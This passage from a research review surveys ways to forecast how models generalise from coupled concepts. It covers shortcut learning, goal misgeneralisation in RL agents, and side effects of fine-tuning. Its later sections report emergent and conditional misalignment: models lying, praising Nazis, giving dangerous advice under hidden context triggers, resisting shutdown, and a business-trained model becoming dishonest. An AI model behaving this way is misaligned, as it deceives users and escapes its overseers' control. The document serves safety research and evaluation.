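CI treats all overlap as harmful, but some of it may be useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress lists of the words in a passage and then reconstruct them. Some of the networks, especially the most tightly compressed ones, gave similar directions to words that often appeared together. "December" then helped the network reconstruct "Christmas", usually correctly.

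This might explain why, in the two-hop results on OLMo and Qwen, errors did not fall steadily with CI among roughly the top 10% of questions. Lu and colleagues suggest that some of the concepts in those questions may overlap in a helpful way.

Prieto and colleagues note that the overlap helps less when an input departs from the correlations in the training data. In a passage about December that doesn't involve Christmas, the overlap could make Christmas seem present. CI would not flag this risk because it covers only the concepts in the input. It therefore makes sense to test tightly coupled concepts each without the other, even if the model handles the pair well.

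### Reading a classifier's weights

For classifiers, Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, look for learned couplings in the weights. Their method, originally called WASP and now BEE, begins by setting each class's weights to CLIP's embedding of the class name, such as "fire truck". Training then moves the weights towards whatever helps to separate the classes. Since CLIP embeds words and images in the same space, the researchers can check which concepts the weights end up close to. They discard concepts that relate to what a class is and score the others:

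score = similarity to this class's weights − lowest similarity to any class's weights

In a CLIP model trained on ImageNet, this method linked "firemen" to the class "fire truck". To test the link, the researchers generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen. Adding firemen cut accuracy from 100% to 5.3%, and the model labelled 93.4% of the pictures with firemen "fire truck". The method had predicted both the combination likely to cause errors and the wrong label the model would give.

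The researchers also tested ten other models trained on ImageNet on the pictures with firemen. Accuracy ranged from 4.6% for AlexNet, an early network, to 81.5% for Swin-B, a much later one. Counting firemen and fire trucks in ImageNet could have revealed the risk for all these models, but not which ones were badly affected.

Păduraru and colleagues also compared BEE with Lg, a method that uses only the data. They removed every counterexample from a set of bird photographs, so water birds appeared only on water and land birds only on land. They then trained classifiers to avoid relying on the concepts each method found. Accuracy on the hardest group was 57.9% with BEE's concepts, 50.4% with Lg's and 43.2% with no correction. On photographs of celebrities, where the task was to recognise blond hair, accuracy was between 8% and 11% in all three cases, so neither method helped much.

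### Checking how the model reached an answer

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) predict whether a model's answer is right by checking whether the model used its normal method. In one task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct is asked whether a price falls between two limits. The researchers find where the model stores an intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit. They then copy that result from a new question into questions the model is known to answer correctly. If those answers change as they should, the model probably worked out the intermediate result properly, so they predict that its answer to the new question is right.

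When the currency symbol was changed, the copying method had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.63 for the model's own confidence. A standard probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, fell from 0.96 on familiar questions to 0.63. The copying method did best in eight of ten such changes across five tasks. It needs the actual question and several extra runs of the model, so it can check an answer but cannot forecast errors on questions that nobody has written yet.

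### The cost of waiting for a trained model

All of these methods need a trained model, while counts can warn a developer before training begins.

| Method | Needs the training data | Needs a trained model | Needs the test input |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Co-occurrence counts** | yes | no | no |
| **Compositional interference** | no | yes | only a sample, to choose the layer |
| **Classifier weights (BEE)** | yes | yes | no |
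| **Attention patterns** | no | yes, and many similar ones for comparison | no |
| **Copying intermediate results** | no | yes | yes |

Once a model exists, CI takes little work to compute. With 1,000 facts and ten languages, a developer needs representations of only 1,010 concepts to rank 10,000 combinations, and has to translate only the sample of questions used to choose the layer. But computing CI requires access to the model's activations, which companies that sell a model through an online service rarely provide.

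Internal measurements can also help a developer choose between finished models. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) compared two released versions of each of 20 image classifiers. The newer version was always more accurate on ImageNet, but the older version did better on new kinds of images when it scored higher on two measures of its internal representations. One of these measures is the number of dimensions along which images of the same class vary.

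If a warning comes only after training, the developer has to fine-tune the model, retrain it or restrict its use. Training a small model first and measuring CI in it might give an earlier warning. The SCAN copies suggest that rankings can carry over between models of the same size, but Lu and colleagues did not test whether they carry over from a small model to a large one.

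## Predicting which of two coupled concepts a model will follow

Counting shows which two cells are empty in the Spanish code example, but not how a classifier will label inputs that fall in them. That depends on which of the two concepts the model learns more easily.

Researchers fine-tuned a language model to separate Spanish code from English prose. When they gave it Spanish prose and English code, it classified the text by language rather than by whether it was code.

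### Why models prefer some concepts

Neural networks tend to learn the simplest rule that works, which researchers call *simplicity bias*. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) tested this on artificial data in which any one of several concepts was enough to determine the right answer. A single threshold on the simplest concept's scale separated the classes, while the classes alternated in five or seven bands along the scales of the more complex concepts.

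Scrambling the simplest concept reduced the networks' AUC to 0.5, the level of random guessing, while scrambling all the others left it at 1.0, so the networks relied only on the simplest concept. Adding more of the complex concepts did not change this.

Simplicity is easy to define for bands on a scale but not for concepts such as "Spanish" or "lying". In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that earlier studies used partly artificial images because the field had no rigorous general definition of a feature. They provide one and prove that the bias exists, but only for networks with one hidden layer.

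*Gradient starvation* explains how an early lead can become permanent. With the usual loss function, each training example changes the network in proportion to the remaining error, 1 − p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer. Once the network has learned to use language and p has risen from 0.5 to 0.99, the error is 50 times smaller, down from 0.5 to 0.01, which leaves little signal for learning about code.

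*Gradient Starvation* (2020) shows this with points on a plane. After a small shift in the points let a straight line separate the classes, a network learned to use only the points' horizontal position. Longer training did not change this, nor did several standard regularisation methods, a different optimiser or a different architecture.

The frequency of each concept can sometimes help predict which one the model will learn faster at first. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which introduced the term "gradient starvation", analysed a class in which one concept was present in every example and another in only some. The more frequent concept starved the rarer one of gradient. But frequency doesn't help when two concepts appear in exactly the same examples, as Spanish and code do, because their counts are equal.

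### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties that affect which concept a model uses. *Predictivity* is how often the concept alone gives the right label, which an auditor can count. *Availability* is how easily the model can extract the concept from the input, which depends on the form of the input and the model.

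To vary predictiveness and signal strength separately, the researchers generated data with two concepts, one that was 90% predictive and another that was no more predictive but had a stronger signal in the input. They then tested the trained networks on 900 combinations of the two concepts and compared the networks' choices with those of a statistically optimal classifier.

When both concepts were 90% predictive, the networks relied more on the one with the stronger signal. When the difference in signal was large enough, they favoured the less predictive concept. For example, they relied too much on an 85% predictive concept when its signal was 64 times as strong. This bias was larger in deeper networks.

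Hermann and colleagues also derive a rule for wide networks with one hidden layer and a common type of unit, the ReLU. Such a network is more sensitive to the concept with the larger value of

a × μ

where a is the strength of the signal and μ is the number of standard deviations between a class's average and the dividing line. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a μ of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04. The less predictive concept therefore wins once its signal is more than 1.28 / 1.04 = 1.23 times as strong. The proof relies on several approximations and gives only the direction of the bias, so the bias may be tiny just above that threshold. The same analysis finds no such bias in purely linear networks.

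In images, availability seems to depend partly on size. When ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, was trained on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both indicated the label, it favoured the larger shape even when that shape was less predictive. This may help explain why classifiers rely on backgrounds, since a pasture usually fills more of a photograph than the cow does.

Experiments on Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs with land or water backgrounds, support this explanation. As the background became more predictive in training, accuracy rose sharply for birds in their usual surroundings and fell for birds in the wrong surroundings. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background or removing its colour all improved accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings.

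Availability is harder to measure in real data than to vary in artificial data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), the measured availability of a shortcut rose with its correlation with the right answer, so the measure partly reflects predictivity. On Waterbirds, the measure detected a shortcut that the model learned early but could miss one that it learned later. A forecaster who relied on such a measure might fix the first shortcut and fail to predict the second.

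### One number per concept

Researchers have trained text classifiers on coupled concepts and measured which concept the models followed. They used 37 yes/no concepts, including Spanish, code, a hedging tone, lying and the presence of a planted random string, which gave 663 usable pairs.

For each pair, they filled all four cells of the grid with short passages, most written by a language model. They trained a classifier on two opposite cells, such as Spanish code and English prose, and tested it on the other two. Then they swapped the training and test cells, which gave 1,326 contests in all. The main tests used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model. The researchers fine-tuned the whole model in some tests and trained only a linear probe on its activations in others.

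The result of a contest is the average, over the two test cells, of the log-odds that the classifier follows concept A instead of B:

D(A, B) = ½ (log-odds in one test cell + log-odds in the other)

Suppose a classifier follows language with 99% probability on Spanish prose and 95% on English code. The log-odds are ln(99/1) = 4.6 and ln(95/5) = 2.9, so D, their average, is about 3.8 in favour of language.

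The researchers then looked for a single number for each concept, its *feature strength* s, such that

D(A, B) ≈ s_A − s_B

Chess ratings work similarly. Each player has one number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts the result. If language had a strength of 5 and code had a strength of 1.2, the forecast would be 3.8, or odds of about 45 to 1 that the classifier follows language.

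The forecasts were tested by leaving out one pair of concepts at a time, recalculating the concepts' strengths from the other pairs, and predicting which concept the model would follow in the omitted pair.

| | Fine-tuned model | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| **Winners predicted correctly** | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| **Sets of three concepts with a consistent order** | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| **Rank correlation with results on other language models** | 0.82–0.92 | 0.98–0.99 |

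Guessing would get half the winners right, so this is a large improvement on counts. But the test is fairly easy, because each concept in the missing pair had appeared in dozens of other contests. A developer with a new concept would first have to run contests between it and concepts of known strength, and the results do not show how many would be enough.

Language and leetspeak (replacing letters with digits), which both affect nearly every word of a passage, were among the strongest concepts. Lying, harmful advice, sycophancy and a writer's references to being an AI were among the weakest. The results were largely the same for a model with 27 billion parameters, although harmful advice was stronger there.

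In one test, a lie detector was trained on data in which all the lies were emotional and all the truthful passages were neutral in tone. It then classified a neutral passage about ocean tides as truthful, at odds of about 270 to 1, even though every sentence in the passage was false. Developers who collect examples of lying should therefore check what else those examples have in common, because the classifier will probably learn that instead.

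### Why one number works for probes

Some simple algebra explains the results for probes. Suppose the model represents a passage as a fixed starting point, plus or minus half of a vector u_A for concept A, plus or minus half of a vector u_B for concept B. The two training classes then differ by u_A + u_B, and a simple probe scores passages along that direction. A test passage that has A but not B gets the score

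½ (u_A − u_B) · (u_A + u_B) = ½ (‖u_A‖² − ‖u_B‖²)

A positive score means that the probe follows A, so it follows whichever concept has the longer vector. If A's vector has length 3 and B's has length 2, the score is ½(9 − 4) = 2.5. Each concept's strength is half the squared length of its vector, regardless of which concept it is paired with.

This is compatible with the finding by Hermann and colleagues that linear models have little bias towards available concepts, because the two concepts in their data sometimes disagreed. Examples where the concepts disagree help a linear model learn how much weight to give each one, and perfectly coupled training data contains no such examples.

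A developer can measure these vectors in an existing model before training a classifier on it. For probes, the average difference in activations between passages with and without a concept predicts the concept's strength well. This average is less reliable for fine-tuned models, which respond more strongly to small planted marks than it suggests. The difference at the last word-piece before the model's answer is a better predictor for them. Its rank correlation with strength in fine-tuning is 0.85, compared with 0.63 for the passage average.

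The rank correlation between the strengths for probes and those for fine-tuned models was only 0.63. A forecast for one kind of classifier may therefore be wrong for the other, even when both are trained on the same passages.

### Naming the concept, and other exceptions

A developer can also tell the model which concept to use, for example by asking it to judge only how many specific figures a passage contains and ignore everything else. During fine-tuning, such instructions usually made the model follow the named concept more, including in most cases where it had been following the other concept more. With the 27-billion-parameter model, they worked quite well even for lying. Probes that averaged over the passage barely changed, because naming a concept had little effect on how the model represented the passage itself.

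Adding examples from the missing cells helps too, and their number mattered more than their share of the training data. Filling one of the two empty cells with correctly labelled passages also corrected the model's behaviour on the other in 69% of pairs. This consistently failed when the gap in strength exceeded about 12.7, which happened mostly when the intended concept was safety-relevant, such as lying.

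Reversing the correlation between two concepts sometimes changed which one the model followed. A single number per concept cannot explain this. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, it followed mood. When they used confident, sad passages and hedged, happy ones, it followed confidence. Whether a model followed sycophancy or hedging also depended on the direction of their correlation. Such reversals were more common when the model represented the two concepts in similar ways, but the researchers found no reliable way to predict them. The reversals almost never occurred with probes.

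The outcome was also unpredictable when two concepts had similar strengths. About 40% of fine-tuning runs on such pairs produced a model that gave nearly every passage the same label, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which concept the model followed. For these pairs, it seems better to forecast that the classifier will be unreliable than to predict which concept it will follow.

An automated AI research system did much of the work under human direction. The researchers give the overall story about an 80% chance of being right, but think at least one conclusion is probably wrong. They did not review the code in detail, and they worry most about the generated passages, which they only spot-checked.

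The passages may have expressed some concepts too faintly. To test this, the researchers made the losing concept more intense, for example by making every sentence a blatant lie. This moved fine-tuned models by 3.7 on the log-odds scale and probes by only 0.22, while clear contests often had margins of 5 to 20. Faint writing could therefore explain some close results but not most of the ranking.

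### The coin in CoinRun

The same ambiguity arises for agents trained by reward. In the CoinRun experiment, reaching the coin and reaching the right end of the level earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent learned to go right. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to adopt unintended goals when these are easier to learn than the intended one or are achieved more often.

"The right-hand end" was ambiguous, because an agent could reach it by moving right or by heading for the wall there. Further tests suggested that the agent's behaviour followed the direction (moving right), but the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, had learned to value the location (the wall). A forecaster who lists only one alternative to the intended goal could easily miss such differences.

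An agent can also pick up a coin by accident while running to the right, so Langosco and colleagues measured, as a baseline, how often an agent would touch the coin if it were invisible. In the later *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels with randomly placed coins, only 3.63 percentage points above the baseline. The paper suggests that the difference may come from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

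When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random position in 2% of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to pursue it. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position only within the rightmost 20% of the level during training, but the resulting agent could collect coins anywhere.

Other tasks needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in a maze, where the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner. In later versions, they placed the cheese at random within a larger area around that corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large.

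An agent can also learn an unintended goal that matches the intended one only imperfectly. In another game, agents earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training, so collecting every key was useful. When the ratio was reversed, the agents still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests.

### Shapes, colours and earlier goals

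In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to use an agent's training history to predict which goal it will pursue. They trained 298 agents to find an object in small mazes. Each training goal had a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents had one goal and others had two in succession. Many also trained with a *distractor*, an object that had no effect on reward.

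They then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. The tests covered all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including objects with a colour and shapes that had never been training goals. Each agent had 100 attempts at each pair.

Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. Scores fitted to three-quarters of an agent's results, with one score per object, correctly predicted which object the agent preferred in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This resembles the feature-strength result, although here each agent has its own scores.

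Shape usually influenced choices more than colour did. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses, but one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects. In an earlier test by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to find a yellow diagonal line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. The thin line may have been harder to recognise than its colour. A forecaster should therefore estimate how strongly each shape and colour influences the agent instead of assuming that shape always matters more.

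Goals from early training also persisted. An agent trained on one object and then another still valued the colour and shape of the first. If the two goals shared a concept, the second round of training strengthened that concept and left the new concept weaker than if the agent had trained on the second goal alone. Brown and Young note that this is consistent with gradient starvation.

### Latent policy gradients

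Brown and Young forecast these preferences with *latent policy gradients*, a method that models an agent using ten hidden numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes, instead of its 4.8 million parameters. The method simulates how training changes those ten numbers.

Let w be the list of hidden numbers and g the list of concepts in the training goal, with 1 for present and 0 for absent. A matrix S, the *saliency matrix*, sets how strongly the agent learns about each concept. The agent's current value for the goal is v = g · Sw, and training raises it to a target T. If the agent trains without a distractor until its preferences settle, the new numbers are

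w_new = w + [(T − v) / ‖Sᵀg‖²] Sᵀg

This is a projection, which moves w to the nearest point where the goal has the value T. It does not reset the other numbers, so traces of earlier goals remain.

Suppose the training goal is a red cross. Every shape has a saliency of 2, every colour has a saliency of 1, the target value is 4, and all the hidden numbers start at zero.

1. **Find the direction.** Sᵀg is 1 for red and 2 for cross, and its squared length is 1² + 2² = 5.
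2. **Update the hidden numbers.** The goal's value has to rise by 4, so red gets (4/5) × 1 = 0.8 and cross gets (4/5) × 2 = 1.6.
3. **Calculate the values.** Multiplying each number by its saliency gives 0.8 for red and 3.2 for cross, which add up to the target of 4.

A blue cross therefore has a value of 3.2 and a red ring 0.8. If the agent reaches one of them, the probability that it is the cross is

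e^3.2 / (e^3.2 + e^0.8) = 92%

The full method also allows the agent to reach neither object, an option with a value of zero. The probabilities are then 88% for the cross, 8% for the ring and 4% for neither.

Shapes are twice as salient as colours here but get four times the value, because saliency affects both how much the agent learns and how much the learned number counts. The squared lengths in the probe calculation have a similar effect.

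Now suppose the agent trains on a red ring afterwards. The ring's value starts at 0.8 because it is red, so it has to rise by only 3.2. Applying the formula again gives the middle column:

| Concept | Red cross only | Red cross, then red ring | Red ring only |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Red** | 0.80 | 1.44 | 0.80 |
| **Cross** | 3.20 | 3.20 | 0 |
| **Ring** | 0 | 2.56 | 3.20 |

The cross keeps its value, red becomes stronger, and the ring ends up weaker than if the agent had trained only on it. Brown and Young observed these patterns in their agents. In this simplified case, the agent would prefer a blue cross to a blue ring, although its most recent goal was a ring.

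The real method estimates the saliencies from observed choices and lets training on one concept affect the value of another. It fits 57 parameters, shared across all agents. The estimated squared strengths were 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds, which fits the agents' choice of red over diamonds and crosses over red. Black was among the weakest at 1.6, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

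Brown and Young tested the method on training histories it had not seen. In the hardest tests, they fitted it only to agents with one goal and used it to predict agents with two, or fitted it only to agents without distractors and used it to predict agents with distractors. The table shows the method's average error in KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect forecast.

| Forecast | Held-out histories | Two goals, fitted on one | Distractors, fitted without |
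|---|---|---|---|
| **Full method** | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| **Ignoring the order of goals** | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| **Using only the last goal** | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| **Equal chance for every outcome** | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

For agents with two goals, the method's error was roughly half that of an uninformed guess, even though it was trained only on agents with one goal. Using the whole training history worked much better than using only the last goal. Including the order of the goals helped less, so a version that ignores order may be good enough for many forecasts.

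Brown and Young trained small agents in a single type of maze, with only one agent for each history, so some of the differences between agents may come from chance. The method also assumes that an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape, which would be hard to apply to goals that do not divide as neatly into parts.

### Searching for levels that separate two goals

If a few levels with the coin elsewhere can correct an agent, a training method could search for such levels automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies methods that do this. The paper calls a level *distinguishing* if pursuing the unintended goal there can give a poor result on the intended one.

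Standard training tries to maximise an agent's average reward. Suppose 1% of levels are distinguishing and rewards range from 0 to 1. An agent that always pursues the wrong goal then loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that usually ends within 0.02 of the best possible average could easily produce that agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this risk exists whenever the share of distinguishing levels is no larger than the shortfall allowed in training.

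The alternative is to minimise the worst-case *regret*:

regret = best achievable reward in a level − the agent's reward

An agent that runs past the coin has high regret in levels where the coin is elsewhere. A second program, the adversary, searches for levels with high regret and gives the agent more practice on them. The researchers prove that if training gets within 0.02 of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent will be within 0.02 of the best possible average reward on any mix of the available levels.

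The proof assumes that the adversary can find the worst levels, which real programs cannot always do. In experiments with three maze games, standard training needed about 10% distinguishing levels to produce the intended behaviour in two games and about 1% in the third. The 2% that worked in CoinRun may therefore not be enough for other tasks.

Regret-based training usually needed fewer distinguishing levels than standard training. In a game where the cheese was usually in one corner, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, while standard training needed about 10%. The most advanced method replayed and edited difficult levels and calculated the best achievable reward exactly. It worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%.

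The best achievable reward can rarely be calculated exactly outside simple games. When the same method had to estimate it from the agent's past results, it did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests. The agent rarely did well in levels that distinguished the two concepts, so the method underestimated how much better the agent could have done.

An adversary that only replays training levels cannot help if none of them separates the two goals. In one of the games, an adversary that could edit levels to separate the goals prevented the problem even when training started with no such levels. But the developer still needs a reward that is correct in the new levels.

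### What remains possible when two goals always agree

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formally define this ambiguity in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if exactly the same ways of acting are best for both under every set of conditions used in training. They consider cases where, under some other conditions, every way of acting that is best for one goal does very badly on the other.

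There is a proof that if a training method could return any agent that acts optimally in training, it may return one that pursues the wrong goal afterwards. The proof doesn't establish how likely this is, and real training methods favour some rules over others, as the preference for language over code shows.

One of their examples is a model trained on an engineer's labels to predict whether code is correct. If the engineer labels all the training code correctly, the model could learn to predict either whether code is correct or whether the engineer would think so. These predictions would differ on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

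If the engineer does make mistakes in training and the model can learn their pattern, the model gets the most reward by predicting the engineer's judgement, including the errors. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in this case, any agent that always maximises the training reward will copy the engineer instead of reporting what it believes about the code.

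## Forecasting side effects of fine-tuning data

In the examples so far, the training data contained both of the concepts that a model confused, so an auditor could have counted them. Fine-tuning a language model can also change its behaviour on subjects that the fine-tuning data never mentions. Such a change, called a *side effect*, is harder to forecast because a four-cell grid needs two concepts, and one of them, the behaviour, may be absent from the data.

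### Insecure code and old bird names

The best-known case comes from a 2025 study in which Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to answer programming requests with insecure code without warning the user. The models then misbehaved in conversations unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) gives examples that include praising Nazis, lying in answer to factual questions and giving dangerous medical advice. This is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on many other subjects, often in worse ways than it was trained to.

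*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises the original study's two comparison datasets. Secure code had no such effect, and neither did insecure code that the user had requested for teaching purposes. A search for security flaws would therefore have flagged a dataset that seemed harmless along with the harmful one.

In a second 2025 study, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated bird names. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model took on a nineteenth-century persona. Most likely, the model had already linked the names with that period before fine-tuning, because they appear mostly in old books. A filter for harmful content would not remove anything from a list of bird names.

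Ye and colleagues list stranger cases, in which fine-tuning on plain number sequences written by another model gave the fine-tuned model a preference for a particular animal or tree.

A forecast of "misalignment" would be too vague to be much use. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measured eight behaviours separately and found that models with similar overall rates can differ markedly in which behaviours changed. A model with a low overall rate can also show a large change in one behaviour.

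### Business training and dishonesty in Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a side effect of this kind in a commercial model. Anthropic found that training the previous version, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in dealing with hostile AI agents had "inadvertently contributed to misaligned behavior including dishonesty", and removed that training for Opus 4.8.

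The removal also reduced the model's earnings in a simulated business. In Vending-Bench 2, where a model runs a vending-machine business for a year, Opus 4.8 did not show the same misbehaviour, but it started with $500 and finished with $2,992 at the highest effort setting, compared with $10,937 for Opus 4.7. Anthropic says the newer model was easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

Ye and colleagues attribute the dishonesty to a "business skill dataset", but Anthropic mentions only "training" and does not describe its contents. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a count would have helped anyone foresee the dishonesty. If the training rewarded bluffing in negotiations, for example, the data already contained dishonesty that someone could have marked. Anthropic also doesn't estimate how much of the dishonesty came from this training.

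### Misalignment tied to a context

Co-occurrence is most clearly involved when a model misbehaves only in a context that accompanied bad behaviour in its training data. Dubiński and colleagues call this *conditional misalignment*. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish was poisonous and every other dish was safe. With 20% fish recipes, the grid looks like this:

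| | Poisonous | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Fish** | 20% | none |
| **Other dishes** | none | 80% |

The same two cells are empty here as in the example of Spanish code and English prose. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question specified the maritime industry. The rate was also zero for a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% for one bored on a fishing trip.

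An auditor who had counted how often fish and poison appear in the fine-tuning data would have found that neither ever appears without the other, which gives the highest possible normalised PMI. That would have been a good reason to test prompts about fish and the sea, but the auditor could not have predicted from it that the misbehaviour would spread from recipes to advice about money.

Real training data is more likely to contain a few bad examples among many good ones from other sources. To imitate this, the researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the fine-tuned model the same general questions with and without an instruction to answer in a Python format like that of the code examples.

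| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **No instruction, up to 90% insecure code** | below 0.4% | below 2.1% |
| **Python format, 20% insecure code** | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| **Python format, 90% insecure code** | 25.0% | 43.3% |

Without the instruction, even a model trained on 90% insecure code looked safe. With the instruction, raising the share from 20% to 90% made only a small difference for GPT-4o. The link between coding examples and insecure code may matter more than the share, since the coding examples were insecure in every mixture. But these results are averages over eight questions, and on some questions the rate of unsafe answers peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, so a forecast for a single question would be much less reliable.

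Further training on 10,000 helpful conversations helped more. After it, a GPT-4o model that had first trained only on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the plain questions. With the Python format, the rate was 0.41%. That is roughly ten times the rate without the format, and ordinary tests would miss it.

The teaching dataset from the original study was less harmless than it had seemed. When Dubiński and colleagues put their questions in a similar classroom setting, a GPT-4.1 model trained on that data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time, so the effect of the same data and context can vary between models.

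Some developers create a coupling on purpose. In *inoculation prompting*, they add an instruction to the training examples that asks for the bad behaviour or makes it acceptable, hoping the model will connect the behaviour with the instruction and act normally without it. Dubiński and colleagues tried this on a dataset of innocent-looking personal answers that together fit Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, the models gave Hitler as their name 31% of the time when the question had the same format as the training examples. With inoculation, they almost never gave that name when no instruction was present, but gave it nearly every time when they received the training instruction.

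Other instructions also triggered the behaviour, including some that shared only a few words with the original and one that had the opposite meaning. In a second version of the experiment, only instructions very close to the original triggered it, so it is hard to say how much an instruction can usually differ and still have this effect. Even so, a tester who has found a suspicious instruction should try prompts that share its wording, which word counts are good at finding, as well as prompts that share its meaning.

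*Chunky Post-Training* describes a milder version of the problem in commercial models. Developers assemble fine-tuning data from separate collections, each with its own style and purpose, and a model can learn to treat a collection's style as a cue for the behaviour it teaches. When GPT-5.1 was given a few plain sentences about what to do in different weather, it turned them into Python code, apparently because they repeated "if". When Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it said this was incorrect and gave 13 as the correct answer.

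Nobody outside the companies can check what caused these two errors. But Tülu 3's data is public, and the researchers traced many failures there to simple causes, such as an unnoticed correlation within one collection. Counting co-occurrences could have revealed some of these causes before training, if the right features had been included.

### Whether people and language models can foresee side effects

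An expert reader might be able to guess a behaviour that is missing from the data, even if counting can't reveal it. Ye and colleagues tested this with datasets of about 150 examples. Each dataset causes a model trained on it to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or speaking as if from the nineteenth century. An automated search produced 6,575 of these datasets, favouring data that looked ordinary and had effects that were hard to predict.

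Ye and colleagues recruited 25 machine-learning researchers for a study of 64 of these datasets. Each participant read nine datasets and chose which of the eight behaviours each one would cause. Participants saw ten examples at first and could open the rest. One of the nine datasets was an attention check with an obvious answer, and Ye and colleagues excluded the four people who got it wrong. The other 21 made 168 predictions, spending a median of 2.6 minutes on each.

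Many of the datasets turned out to cause several of the eight behaviours, so the main score counts any of them as correct. The table also gives a stricter score, which accepts only the behaviour the search targeted.

| | Any behaviour the data caused | Intended behaviour only |
|---|---|---|
| **Researchers** | 63% | 21% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 86% | 57% |
| **Random guessing** | 50% | 12.5% |

The main score makes the forecasts look better than they were. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets caused. Giving that answer every time, without reading any data, would have beaten the researchers. The stricter score is better evidence that the model had learned something from the examples, and on that score it was right nearly three times as often as the researchers.

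Neither score is much evidence of how well forecasters would do on ordinary fine-tuning data. The search favoured datasets with surprising effects, which made the task unusually hard. But the forecasters chose from a list of eight behaviours, which made it easier, and a developer has no such list.

Larger language models were not reliably better at forecasting side effects. The side effects often carried over between fine-tuned models of different sizes. The search used a model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of the datasets had the same side effect on all five of the other models tested, which ranged from 1 billion to 14 billion parameters. A developer could therefore try a dataset on a small model first, which takes less compute. This trial is less reliable when forecasts fail, which is when developers most need it. Only 53% of the datasets that all the language-model forecasters got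 wrong had the same side effect on all five models, compared with 84% of those whose effects the forecasters had predicted. Some side effects also did not reappear when the researchers repeated the fine-tuning on the same data.

Developers usually want to know whether a dataset will cause a problem at all, which seems to be a harder question. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would clearly increase one of 16 failures, such as deception or sycophancy. Some of the datasets were harmless. When asked directly, 17 leading language models had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0.5 is chance. Models asked to forecast their own behaviour had an AUC of 0.45.

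Chen and colleagues did much better by splitting the question into four parts:

1. **The failure.** How often has it appeared after fine-tuning on other datasets?
2. **The specific push.** How strongly does the data push a model towards this failure, in the judgement of a language model that has searched through it?
3. **The general push.** How strongly does the data push towards whichever failure it encourages most?
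4. **The model.** How often does it already show the failure before fine-tuning?

A logistic regression fitted to results from weaker models turned the answers into a probability. It reached an AUC of 0.80 on stronger models and new datasets. It relied almost entirely on one of the two ratings of the data, the general one. This suggests that a reader can more easily judge whether a dataset is bad for a model than predict which failure will follow.

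The method's probabilities were only moderately more accurate than forecasting the average rate every time. Chen and colleagues report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the failure increased, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. The failure increased in about 22% of the test cases, and forecasting 22% every time would score 0.172. Their method scored 0.134. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same four answers in its prompt, ranked the cases almost as well as the regression but scored 0.206, which is worse than always forecasting 22%.

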